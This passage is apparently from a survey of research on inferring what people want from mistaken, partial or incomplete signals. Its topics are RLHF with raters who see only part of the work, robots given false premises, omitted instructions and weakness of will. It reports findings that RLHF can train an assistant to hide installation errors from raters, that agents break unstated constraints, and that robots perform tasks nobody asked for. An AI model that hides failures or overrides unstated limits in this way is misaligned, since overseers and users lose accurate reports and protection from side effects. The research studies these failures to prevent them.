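The researchers tried the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. Using the method, the researchers found that the players' actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. The method then used each key press to infer where the player expected the craft to go next, and fired whichever thruster would bring it closest to that position. With this help, the players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less.

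The assistant sometimes replaced the action a player had chosen, yet players felt that it carried out their intentions better. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not a significant change.

Instead of holding a false belief about gravity, the players may have understood the game perfectly but reacted slowly, which would also make them play as if the game were slower than it is. The same help would work in either case, so the difference hardly matters for assistance, but it would matter for a machine meant to correct the player's belief. The pictures that Reddy and colleagues inferred were simple, with no more than seven adjustable numbers in the tasks with continuous movement, and the method assumes that the person's picture stays the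 same.

In a separate simulation, a program used a false model of a small grid to move towards a goal. A standard learner, which assumed that this model was correct, inferred the wrong rewards. When the learner instead used the model that the new method had recovered, it inferred accurate rewards.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters in RLHF may judge work they have not fully seen. Someone who asks an AI assistant to install software may read only the log, and someone who asks it a question may not see the web pages it consulted. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF learns from such raters.

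Each sequence of events s has a true return G(s), which is the sum of the rewards along the way. The rater sees only an observation o, such as a log, and forms a belief B(s|o), the probability that s happened given o. The belief matrix collects these probabilities, with a row for each observation and a column for each sequence of events. To get the return that the rater perceives, one multiplies each true return by the rater's probability for it and adds up the results:

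perceived return of o = Σ B(s|o) × G(s), summed over all s.

Lang and colleagues assume the rater compares these perceived returns in the noisy-rational way. Standard RLHF assumes the rater saw everything, so it treats the perceived return of the log as the true return of the events behind it. Training then favours whatever looks best to the rater.

Suppose an assistant has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a toolkit that lets programs use the card for calculation. It earns 1 point for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. The assistant can also switch off the installation's error messages, but it loses 1 more point if this hides a failure.

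If the installation fails openly, the total is 1 − 5 = −4, and the rater can see that from the log. If it fails with the errors hidden, the true total is −5, but the log shows only the drivers. The log would look the same if the assistant had stopped after installing them, for a total of 1. A rater who thinks the two explanations equally likely perceives a return of 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, and so rates the hidden failure above the open one even though its true total is lower.

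The following table gives the average returns for two cases. In the easy case, the installation succeeds half the time, and a rater who sees a log that doesn't mention CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In the hard case, the installation succeeds 10% of the time, and the rater thinks that chance is 90%.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | Easy case: true | Easy case: perceived | Hard case: true | Hard case: perceived |
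|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the easy case, the assistant should log its errors, but RLHF trains it to hide them because hiding them has the highest perceived return, 4.5. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Behavior meets their definition if, compared with the best behavior, it looks better to the rater and makes the rater overestimate the return by more on average. Here the rater overestimates it by 1.5 points. The definition does not require any intent from the assistant.

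In the hard case, the assistant should stop after the drivers. But the rater would probably think the short log hid a failure, so RLHF trains the assistant to attempt an installation that will almost certainly fail, and to log the result. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The behaviour has a lower true return than the best one, but the rater underestimates its return by less. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they have done, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

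Making raters more suspicious therefore does not solve the problem. In this example, a suspicion above 83% prevents the assistant from hiding errors, but it also leads raters to penalise the assistant for stopping when it should. Lang and colleagues prove that the problem is general when each sequence of events always produces the same observation. If the behaviour RLHF selects is not truly the best, and the best behaviour does not score equally well under RLHF, then the selected behaviour shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

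The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. A rater who knew that the assistant always tries CUDA with error messages turned off would recognise every silent log as a failure. Real raters lack this knowledge, and training keeps changing the assistant's behaviour.

### When the true return can be recovered

Given what the rater believes on seeing each observation, a learner can search for the returns that, averaged over those beliefs, would produce the rater's choices. Even with unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the rater, it can identify the right returns only if no others would produce the same choices.

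Lang and colleagues state the condition in terms of changes to the returns. The changes that leave every perceived return as it was form the kernel of the belief matrix, ker B. If returns are sums of rewards for individual steps, any change to them must also be such a sum, and the set of these sums is im Γ. The learner can recover the true return, up to a constant that affects all behaviour equally, exactly when zero is the only element that ker B and im Γ share.

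The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched the errors off, so a learner can infer only the average value of the two cases from the rater's choices. If the rater thinks they are equally likely, the rater will make the same choices if both are worth 10 as if an installation with normal logging is worth 0 and one with the errors off is worth 20. A learner that settles on the second pair of values will train the assistant to hide errors, even though its model of the rater's beliefs is correct.

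Another example passes the test. An assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no trace in the log, so the rater cannot tell it from skipping the installation. The rater's comparisons of other logs determine the value of skipping, because the same steps occur in them. If the rater considers both explanations possible, the perceived return of the log with no trace of NumPy then determines the value of a successful installation.

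The researchers tested the idea on four versions of these examples with a simulated rater. Standard RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them, and a learner that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because several returns still fitted the rater's choices. They also prove that, where the condition holds, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred return. But the learner was given the rater's beliefs in these experiments, and a real learner would have to find out what each rater believes about long and complicated sequences of events.

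### Beliefs about features and beliefs about the future

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a simpler description of what raters believe. People notice features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball, rather than assigning probabilities to complete sequences of events. In an early RLHF experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated hand meant to grasp a ball, and some gave good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that knows these raters believed the hand had grasped the ball can attribute the good ratings to grasping rather than to hovering in front of it.

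In one model, the rater's feedback is the sum of the values of all features, each weighted by how strongly the rater believes it is present. The true return is the sum of the values of the features that are actually present. The learner can recover this return if the rater's beliefs vary enough across observations to distinguish every combination of features that can occur. For example, if raters always believe that two features occur together, the learner cannot infer from their feedback which one they like.

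Nobody has a list of the features that people use, so Lang and Forré prove that the learner can work with a richer set of features, as long as it can express everything that the rater's own features and beliefs can. They suggest building this set from the internal representations of large AI models, but leave the experiments to future work.

A rater can also see everything in a clip but be wrong about what would happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that looks for treasure on a grid and loses 1 point for each step. Clip A shows it taking one step to the left, and clip B shows it taking two steps. A rater who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, may prefer A because it seems to bring the robot closer to the treasure.

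Suppose this rater thinks the treasure is 1 step from the end of clip A and 3 steps from the end of clip B. The rater then expects total costs of 2 and 5, and chooses A. In fact the grid does not wrap, the treasure is 6 steps from the end of clip A, and the totals are 7 and 5. The choice makes sense only in the light of the false belief. What a learner makes of it depends on how it scores the clips:

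- The partial return adds up the rewards within each clip. It allows no role for beliefs about what comes next, although people seem to take the future into account.
- The cumulative advantage measures how each step compares with the best available one. If the learner knows that the grid does not wrap and assumes that the rater knows too, it will conclude that the rater wants the robot at the left edge.
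- The bootstrapped return adds the rewards within the clip to the future reward that the rater expects after it. The learner estimates both parts from the rater's choices.

With the bootstrapped return, the rater's false belief appears as a high expectation at the left edge, separate from the reward for finding the treasure. The learner can keep the reward, discard the expectation and plan a route with its own map. In chess, it could likewise learn that a rater wants to win and likes capturing the queen only as a way of winning.

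Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two assumptions. A reward function must be able to express the person's preferences about the whole future. The person must also judge each clip by the future they imagine after it, and the clip's effect on that imagined future must not last forever. The method does not help with the rater who misreads the video of the robot hand, because that rater's false belief is about the clip itself.

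### Robots and programming agents given false premises

An instruction can also reveal a false belief, as when someone asks a robot for an object that is not there. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, have mostly learned from demonstrations in which the instruction made sense.

Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, trained such a model to check the instruction first. Their training data included requests for plausible but absent objects, such as a safe when the robot could see only a jar, and absurd requests, such as opening an elephant. The robot was supposed to ask "Do you mean jar?" in the plausible cases and refuse the absurd ones. In simulated tests on nine tasks, the model detected all the plausible false premises. It detected all the absurd ones in seven tasks and 80% of them in the other two. A comparison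 model without this training detected none. On ordinary instructions, both models succeeded roughly 40% of the time.

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six models without this training in a simulated kitchen where a robot could perform ten tasks. All six moved the arm in every trial, even when the instruction was blank. The researchers also gave one model, a version of Nvidia's GR00T, instructions that named absent objects. It never held still, and in 63.5% of trials it completed a task nobody had asked for. It carried out 92.5% of valid instructions correctly, so it was not ignoring language.

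Jang and colleagues then trained three copies of the model to hold still when the instruction was blank, random or unrelated to any task. The copies no longer completed tasks on such inputs, but they still performed an unwanted task in 66% to 70% of trials when asked for an absent object, because such a request looks like an ordinary instruction. Hsieh and colleagues trained their model on requests with false premises, which probably explains much of the difference in results, although their test requests also resembled the training ones.

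False premises about causes are harder to detect. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) describes a user who reported a fault in a function that scores how well a program assigns labels. The function was supposed to average its scores over the labels the user selected, but it always averaged over all labels. The user said this happened only when the selection included label 0. An AI programming agent accepted that diagnosis and added a special rule for label 0, which left the real fault in place.

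To test this more widely, Zhang and colleagues took software faults that at least three of five AI models had fixed, and used a language model to add a plausible but wrong diagnosis to each report. They paused the agent once it had gathered the relevant information and looked at what it did next. Some agents checked the diagnosis against the code and rejected it. One read the supposedly faulty lines, found that they only stored a value, and looked elsewhere.

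Across these cases and a set of web tasks with faulty instructions, the models that completed the evaluation acted on unsupported information between 20% and 49% of the time. These rates do not measure how often a wrong diagnosis alone misled the models. A language model judged the responses, and its verdicts matched human ones about three-quarters of the time in a check across the whole benchmark. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current agents.

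### Keeping the end and replacing the means

The user with the faulty function wanted correct averages. The agent added the special rule for label 0 to achieve that, and only because it accepted the user's wrong diagnosis. A learner should treat the user's report as good evidence that the user wants correct averages, but not as evidence that the user wants a special rule for label 0. Similarly, when someone asks for the contents of the petrol bottle because they think it holds gin, the request is as strong evidence that they like gin as it would be if they were right.

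The learner makes this inference by finding a goal that would make the instruction sensible if the person's beliefs were true. It then looks for the best way to reach that goal given the actual facts. If there is gin in the cupboard, the man would presumably want that instead. The instruction also reveals his false belief, which the learner can correct by telling him what is in the bottle.

When a request can't be carried out as stated, knowing the goal behind it may not be enough to choose an alternative. If there is no gin in the house, the man's request gives little indication of whether he would prefer whisky, plain tonic or nothing. The robot that offered a jar in place of a safe had the same problem. It picked the object that was there, but a closed jar is no use to someone who wants to lock away their passport.

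Sometimes the end also depends on a false belief. If the man wants gin because he thinks it will cure his cold, finding him real gin corrects only one of his mistakes. The learner then has to go back another step, to his wish to get better. Each step back makes the inferred goal less likely to rest on a false belief, but also allows more ways of achieving it that the man never mentioned and might not accept.

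## Omitted information

Someone who asks a robot for a gin and tonic does not add that the glass should be clean, or that the gin should not come from the neighbour's cupboard. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained why people can usually leave such things unsaid. He argued that people in conversation cooperate, and that listeners expect speakers to follow certain maxims. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. An owner who insisted on a clean glass would be giving too much, and a human helper might look for a reason, such as a dirty glass last time.

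Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of "some of the apples are red". Hearers often take this to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all the apples would have said so. A machine that reasons in this way needs some idea of why the speaker left something out. There are at least four possible reasons:

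- The listener can supply it. An owner who hands over a bag of eggs does not ask a human helper to keep them whole.
- The speaker wrongly thinks the listener knows it. An owner asks for "the usual mug", but the robot arrived yesterday.
- The speaker never thought of it. An owner tells the robot to vacuum the hall and forgets the half-finished jigsaw on the floor.
- The speaker cannot put it into words, or has not yet decided. An owner wants the living room to look "nicer".

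Leaving out information is harmless only if the listener can fill it in, so "toss it wherever" can be safe to say to a human helper but unsafe to say to a robot.

### What silence is worth as evidence

Suppose that half of all owners mind if a robot cleans the floor with the good towels, and that 90% of those who mind say so in advance. The probability that a silent owner minds is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If only 20% of those who mind say so, the probability is about 44%. If no owner thinks of the question, it stays at 50%, because silence is no evidence. If nearly everyone minds but nobody mentions it, as with broken eggs, the robot should remain nearly certain that a silent owner minds.

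Robots are worse than people at supplying what a speaker leaves to context. *REI-BENCH* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) replaced the names of objects in instructions for a simulated household robot with phrases such as "it" or "the heated one", which a listener could work out from the earlier conversation or the scene. The success rates of planners based on language models fell by between 7.4% and 36.9%. One planner read "the heated one" as a plate when it meant a potato. The language models could interpret such phrases when a prompt pointed out the problem, but often failed while also making a plan. Having the model restate the instruction clearly before planning worked best of the methods tested. The study mostly used small models, because most deployed robots run on them.

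### How much speakers think they have conveyed

People are poor judges of what a listener already knows. For her doctoral thesis at Stanford in 1990, the psychologist Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythms of well-known songs on a table while others tried to name them. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise half of the songs, but the listeners recognised only 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads and found it hard to imagine hearing only the knocks. Psychologists and economists call this difficulty the curse of knowledge.

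Tapping is an unusually poor way to convey a song, but people also overestimate how well they convey ordinary sentences, though by less. In a 2002 study by Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly, speakers read ambiguous sentences aloud and tried to convey one of the two meanings. ("She chased the man on the bicycle" is ambiguous in this way.) The speakers thought their listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but the true figure was 61%. People who knew the intended meaning but only overheard the speakers did not show the same tendency to overestimate, so knowing the meaning does not seem to fully explain the error. Speakers may also overestimate how much their stress and tone help listeners.

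Written messages lack the hints that tone of voice gives. In a 2005 paper, Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and two colleagues reported an experiment in which people sent each other serious or sarcastic statements, and the recipients had to tell which they were. Senders expected recipients to be right about 78% of the time, whether by e-mail or by voice. Recipients were right 73% of the time by voice and 56% of the time by e-mail, when guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

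These studies tested human listeners, and a machine might do better or worse. But the speaker's overconfidence does not depend on who is listening, so a machine should not treat a person's belief that an instruction was clear as strong evidence that it was complete.

### What happens to the things nobody mentions

When a person leaves something out of a goal because it never occurred to them, a machine that pursues only the stated goal can do great harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for a simple model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). A person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each, but gives a robot a goal that mentions only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so at some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot improves the world step by step, as measured by the stated goal, and eventually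 reaches the best result the limits allow.

If the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

That need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. In their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the conditions under which the result becomes arbitrarily bad. For any level of well-being u, the set of possible states at least as good as u must be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. It must also be possible for an unmentioned attribute to fall low enough. Then pursuing any goal that leaves out an attribute eventually takes the person below u,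 whichever attributes the goal includes and however the robot pursues it. They also prove the converse, that without compactness this guarantee of harm fails for some incomplete goal.

The condition usually holds when each further gain in an attribute is worth less than the one before. For example, a robot might be able to work 16 hours a week for an owner who cares about a clean house and a healthy garden. The owner values the week at ln(hours of cleaning) + ln(hours of gardening), so doubling the time spent on either always adds the same value. At first, the robot cleans for 4 hours, gardens for 10 and is idle for 2. The owner then asks it to make the house as clean as possible.

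| Hours cleaning | Hours gardening | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 3.69 |
| 6 | 10 | 4.09 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.16 |
| 12 | 4 | 3.87 |
| 15 | 1 | 2.71 |
| 15.99 | 0.01 | −1.83 |

The robot uses its idle hours first and then takes time from the garden. The house gets cleaner with each row, but the owner is best off at 8 hours each of cleaning and gardening. Below about 3 hours of gardening, the owner is worse off than before giving the instruction, and the loss grows without limit as gardening approaches zero. Because the owner benefits at first, the instruction would look good in a short trial.

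Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the same pattern in a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. Total value rises, levels off and then falls. It also falls eventually if the designers reward any other pair.

The same paper proves that there are ways out, each with its own demands:

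- **Leaving the rest alone.** If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, and the goal correctly values the mentioned ones in that situation, any gain in the stated goal is a real gain. The cleaning robot would use its 2 idle hours, leave the garden its 10 hours, and stop at a value of 4.09.
- **Regular updates.** The person can change the goal or switch the robot off at fixed intervals. This guarantees an improvement if the robot wastes nothing, does not change the world too fast, and always works on the J attributes that matter most at the moment per unit of resources. In the example, the owner would keep asking for cleaning until both tasks got 8 hours.
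- **Both together.** If the robot holds everything else fixed while trading the most valuable attribute against the least valuable one, and the person keeps updating the pair, the process converges to the best possible state.

Without the condition about waste, a robot could ruin the garden to clean for one more second, so the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once.

These remedies help a person who could list everything that matters but can fit only a few items in the goal, and help much less with what the person never thought of. To choose the right attributes for each update, the person has to notice what is becoming scarce, and a robot that leaves everything else alone needs information about what "everything else" includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the unmentioned attributes are probably numerous and unknown.

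Contracts, too, rarely cover every situation, partly because it costs too much to foresee them all and draft the clauses. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the people who write contracts to AI designers, who also have to translate what they want into something that can guide another party's behaviour.

### Reading a stated goal in its context

A robot can treat a stated goal as evidence about what the person wants, instead of asking for a complete goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the problem of interpreting that evidence inverse reward design. In their example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She has in mind only maps of dirt and grass, but the robot then encounters lava, for which she never intended any score.

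The method assumes that the designer chose her reward function because it works well in the situations she considered:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V).

Here V is the value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in those situations. This is the noisy-rational model again, with reward functions as the options and β as the designer's reliability. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true reward given the stated one. In one approximation, the robot computes what the stated reward would make it do on the designer's maps, then learns from that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it. A higher β has the same effect as more demonstrations.

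Those maps had no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same way on them whether the designer hated lava, liked it or did not care. The stated reward therefore gives no evidence about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as before. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −10, 0 or +10, and a detour around the square loses 4 points. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward will drive straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the reward functions it considers plausible. The worst case for lava is −10, so the robot takes the detour.

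In simulations with lava on 5% of the squares, a robot using this method entered lava less often than one that followed the stated reward literally. This was true even when the robot had no category for lava and had to reason from 50 raw measurements of each square. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, since it could then mistake lava for the target.

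The robot can interpret "toss it wherever" the same way. If the owner has only ever said this about cushions and laundry, the words are evidence about how to handle soft things that do not break, but not about how to handle eggs. But the robot has to know which situations the owner had in mind, and this is easier to determine for a set of test maps than for a remark in a hallway.

Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. They also note that their model treats the designer's errors as random, and they leave systematic errors to later work. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward, which isn't true of someone who hasn't yet decided what they want.

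*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward function for each environment. The robot then combines these functions as evidence about one true reward. Designers no longer have to consider every situation at once, but the robot still learns nothing about a situation that none of the environments contains.

### Preferences that people leave in a room

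People are especially likely to forget to mention a preference that their surroundings already satisfy. For example, they rarely think to ask a robot not to break the vases when all the vases are whole. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that the state of a room is evidence of what people want, because they have been acting in it.

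For each possible reward function, the method adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of actions the person could have taken before the robot arrived that would have led to the present state, assuming the person chose actions in the noisy-rational way. It then picks the reward function that makes the present state most likely, allowing for what the robot assumed beforehand, and combines it with the instruction.

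For example, suppose a vase stands in the middle of a room, and half of the convenient routes across would knock it over. If the owner did not care about the vase, it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten crossings. A robot that started with even odds and found the vase intact after ten crossings should therefore be about 99.9% sure that the owner cares about it.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated rooms:

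- Told only to go to a purple door, the robot walked around a vase in its path.
- It avoided stepping on a moving toy train but did not mind the train's changing position. A robot that penalised every change from the initial state broke the train immediately, because that kept it in one place.
- With no instruction at all, a robot that found two apples in a basket picked more. It had inferred that someone wanted to harvest them.
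- When one of two batteries was missing and the toy train was still running, the robot inferred that it could use the other battery to keep the train going. Robots that avoided side effects in general let the train stop in the version where the instruction mentioned only the door.

The method failed when the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken. The vase would have survived whether or not the person cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from finding it intact and walked through it on the way to a new destination. A robot that simply avoided changes did better in this case. The two approaches therefore complement each other, since a robot can use the state of a room to infer which changes people want and avoid changing anything about which the room gives no evidence.

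The tests also relied on strong assumptions. The robot knew exactly how its world worked, which it needs to know to distinguish the effects of people's actions from what would have happened anyway. It also knew where the person had started, and the researchers had listed the relevant features by hand. Real rooms also contain things nobody wants. A robot could infer from a pile of dirty dishes that the owner likes having them there, unless it accounts for the effort of washing them.

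### AI agents with gaps in their instructions

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, measured how AI agents respond to incomplete instructions for computer tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting access to a folder. They wrote a complete version of each of 48 tasks and six incomplete versions, in which either the goal (the result the user wants), the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do) was ambiguous or missing. One task required counting the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asked for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal named the file without asking for any particular result.

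The researchers paired five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input. They ran each pair on every version three times. A run counted as a success if the agent completed the original task and kept to all its constraints, including any the researchers had removed from the instructions.

| Version of the task | Completed | Kept to constraints | Success | Estimated success after clarification |
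|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Missing information reduced success more than ambiguous information did in all three categories. When the instructions left out the goal, the agents usually failed to finish, so the user would at least see that something was wrong. When the constraints were left out, the agents finished as often as with complete instructions, but broke a constraint every time they finished. The requested work looks fine and the damage is elsewhere, as with the cleaning robot.

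The zero makes the agents look more careless than they were. The researchers deliberately included tools that could access protected information, and judged the agents by rules the agents might have had no way of knowing. A sensible human assistant would stay out of a file of passwords without being told, but could not guess every company's approval rules.

The last column is an estimate. No user answered the agents' questions, so for each run in which an agent asked for clarification, Huang and colleagues substituted the same system's average result on the complete version. This assumes that the user would have supplied all the missing information and that the agent would then have done as well as if it had known from the start. Under these assumptions, clarification nearly triples success when the goal is missing but hardly helps when the constraints are missing. A rough calculation from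 the gains suggests that agents asked in about a third of the runs without a goal, but in only about 4% of those without constraints. An agent has much less reason to suspect an unmentioned constraint than to notice that nobody has told it what to produce.

Agents that search the web and write long reports have a similar weakness. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first looked at what real users leave out. Three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks and rewrote their questions until they were satisfied. In 176 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. The missing information included a limit on scope, such as a time or place, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Some questions lacked more than one of these.

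Wen and colleagues then removed such details from questions in three existing tests and gave the questions to three agents. On one test, the score of an agent called DR Tulu fell from 0.79 to 0.62 without the scope, and to 0.29 without any of the three kinds of detail. Removing preferences alone usually did little harm. The agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a user could check the sources and not notice that the answer addressed a different question. For example, when a question about bleeding after tonsil surgery no longer mentioned the surgery, the answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs.

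The scores measure how well an answer served the original question, so an agent could score low and still have answered the vague version well. Questions with all three kinds of detail removed are also vaguer than most of those the researchers really asked. But on the same test, with all the details removed, 74% to 93% of the agents' answers showed no sign that the agent had noticed anything missing. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification 18% of the time, and the other two agents almost never did. In three of four comparisons, answers that stated an assumption and carried on lost more quality than answers that showed no sign of noticing a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed mainly the more serious gaps.

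### Wants that people cannot express or have not settled

People give even less information in feedback than in instructions. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, only about 4% of which contained any feedback. Much of it was as brief as "wrong". A learner can tell from such a comment that the answer failed, but not which part failed or why.

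Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 users to find out why. Some said they simply tried again out of "sheer laziness", and some of the less experienced users did not know they could give feedback. Others struggled to put the problem into words, including one who said, "Sometimes I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it". The systems were partly responsible, because users who had seen an assistant forget their goal or ignore a correction often started a new conversation or did the work themselves. A machine that treats their silence as approval will therefore be wrong.

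In a second study with 20 people, Sharma and colleagues added tools to a chat assistant that let users comment on a particular passage or talk through a vague complaint with the model. People gave better feedback, and gave it more often, with the tools, which suggests that they had some of the missing information but found it hard to express.

Asking for more detail can also produce too much of it. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, had 61 people give tasks to a simulated hospital robot, first in their own words and then as a sequence of steps. When people chose the task themselves, only 23% of their written instructions contained words such as "then" or "after". Without such words, a request to deliver medicine and linen does not specify whether the order matters. The sequences of steps specified too much, because they fixed an order and included steps that the robot could have worked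 out itself. If a nurse says to go to room 1201 and give the patient some medicine, a robot that follows the instruction literally will go to the room first, even if it meets the patient in the corridor.

Li and Porfirio's interface removed steps that later ones implied, which shortened the sequences by about half. People restored few of the deleted steps. The interface then asked whether they cared about each remaining action or only its result, and which tasks could happen in any order. The answers help separate an order that a person wants from one that the format required them to give. The interface was less effective at catching steps that people had forgotten. When the researchers set the task, 7 of 28 filtered sequences still failed to achieve both of its goals, and letting people revise them did not change that.

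Sometimes there is no complete intention to recover. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often come to an AI assistant with a vague goal and work out what they want as they go. Someone who asks for an essay may not have decided what to argue. An assistant that writes the whole essay makes that decision for them, and the draft may limit which alternatives they consider. Asking about preferences the person has not yet formed does not solve this. Jo and colleagues propose that an assistant should first estimate how much the person has decided. It might help someone without a thesis to compare several, and write a full draft for someone who already has an outline.

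The position paper supports its proposal with earlier research and a few examples but does not test it, and some people who ask for an essay want only an essay. Still, the argument affects what a learner can infer from later feedback. If a person had no view about the essay until the assistant wrote it, their approval is weak evidence of what they wanted when they asked, or of what they would have chosen had they seen a different draft first.

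## Acting against one's own values

Suppose a robot's owner thinks it would be better not to eat a packet of crisps, is free to leave it alone, and tells the robot to open it anyway. The owner has used the right words, knows what is in the packet and has left nothing out. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), they have long doubted that it can happen. Plato's Socrates held that nobody who believes another course of action is better will continue with their current one. Reward inference makes a similar assumption when it treats a choice as evidence of what the person thinks is better. If Socrates was wrong, some choices will mislead the learner about what the person thinks is better, even though the person made them knowingly.

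### Davidson's puzzle

The modern debate starts from Donald Davidson's essay "How is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), which appears in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson defines acting against one's better judgement as intentionally doing one thing while believing that one could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered.

Under this definition, a person can act against their own judgment out of a sense of duty as well as for pleasure. In one of Davidson's examples, a man has just relaxed in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and getting up may spoil his sleep, so he judges that he would do better to stay in bed. But the feeling that he ought to brush is too strong for him, and he gets up.

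Two principles that Davidson found hard to deny seem to rule such cases out:

1. If a person wants to do x more than y, and believes that he or she is free to do either, then he or she will do x if he or she intentionally does either of them.
2. If a person judges that it would be better to do x than y, then he or she wants to do x more than y.

People eat crisps even while judging it better to leave them, though it seems that an owner who makes that judgment would leave them.

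Davidson was certain that people sometimes act against a clear judgement without any compulsion. He quotes the philosopher J. L. Austin, who wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse." Austin imagines taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner where there is one for each guest, without snatching or gobbling. Davidson accepted that in other cases the person is not free, or passion clouds their judgement. Medea, in Euripides' play, describes the first kind when she says that her fury is stronger than her afterthoughts. Aristotle described the second, in which the person knows better only in the way a drunk man knows the verses he is muttering.

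Davidson argues that the two principles are compatible with weakness of will because they concern a different kind of judgement. He compares practical reasoning to forecasting the weather. A falling barometer makes rain likely, and a red sky at night makes it unlikely. Both statements can be true on the same evening because each relates the weather to one piece of evidence, and neither is an outright prediction. Similarly, "in view of my health, it is better to leave the crisps" does not contradict "in view of the taste, it is better to eat them". The judgement "in view of everything I know, it is better to leave them" takes in more reasons but is still conditional on them, so it differs from the plain verdict "it is better to leave them".

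On this account, Davidson's principles link wanting and action to the plain verdict. The weak-willed person makes the conditional judgement in favour of leaving the crisps but never reaches the plain verdict that should follow. This is irrational but not contradictory. It breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which tells people to do what they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. The person has a reason to eat the crisps, which is their taste, but no reason to let it prevail over the better reasons for leaving them.

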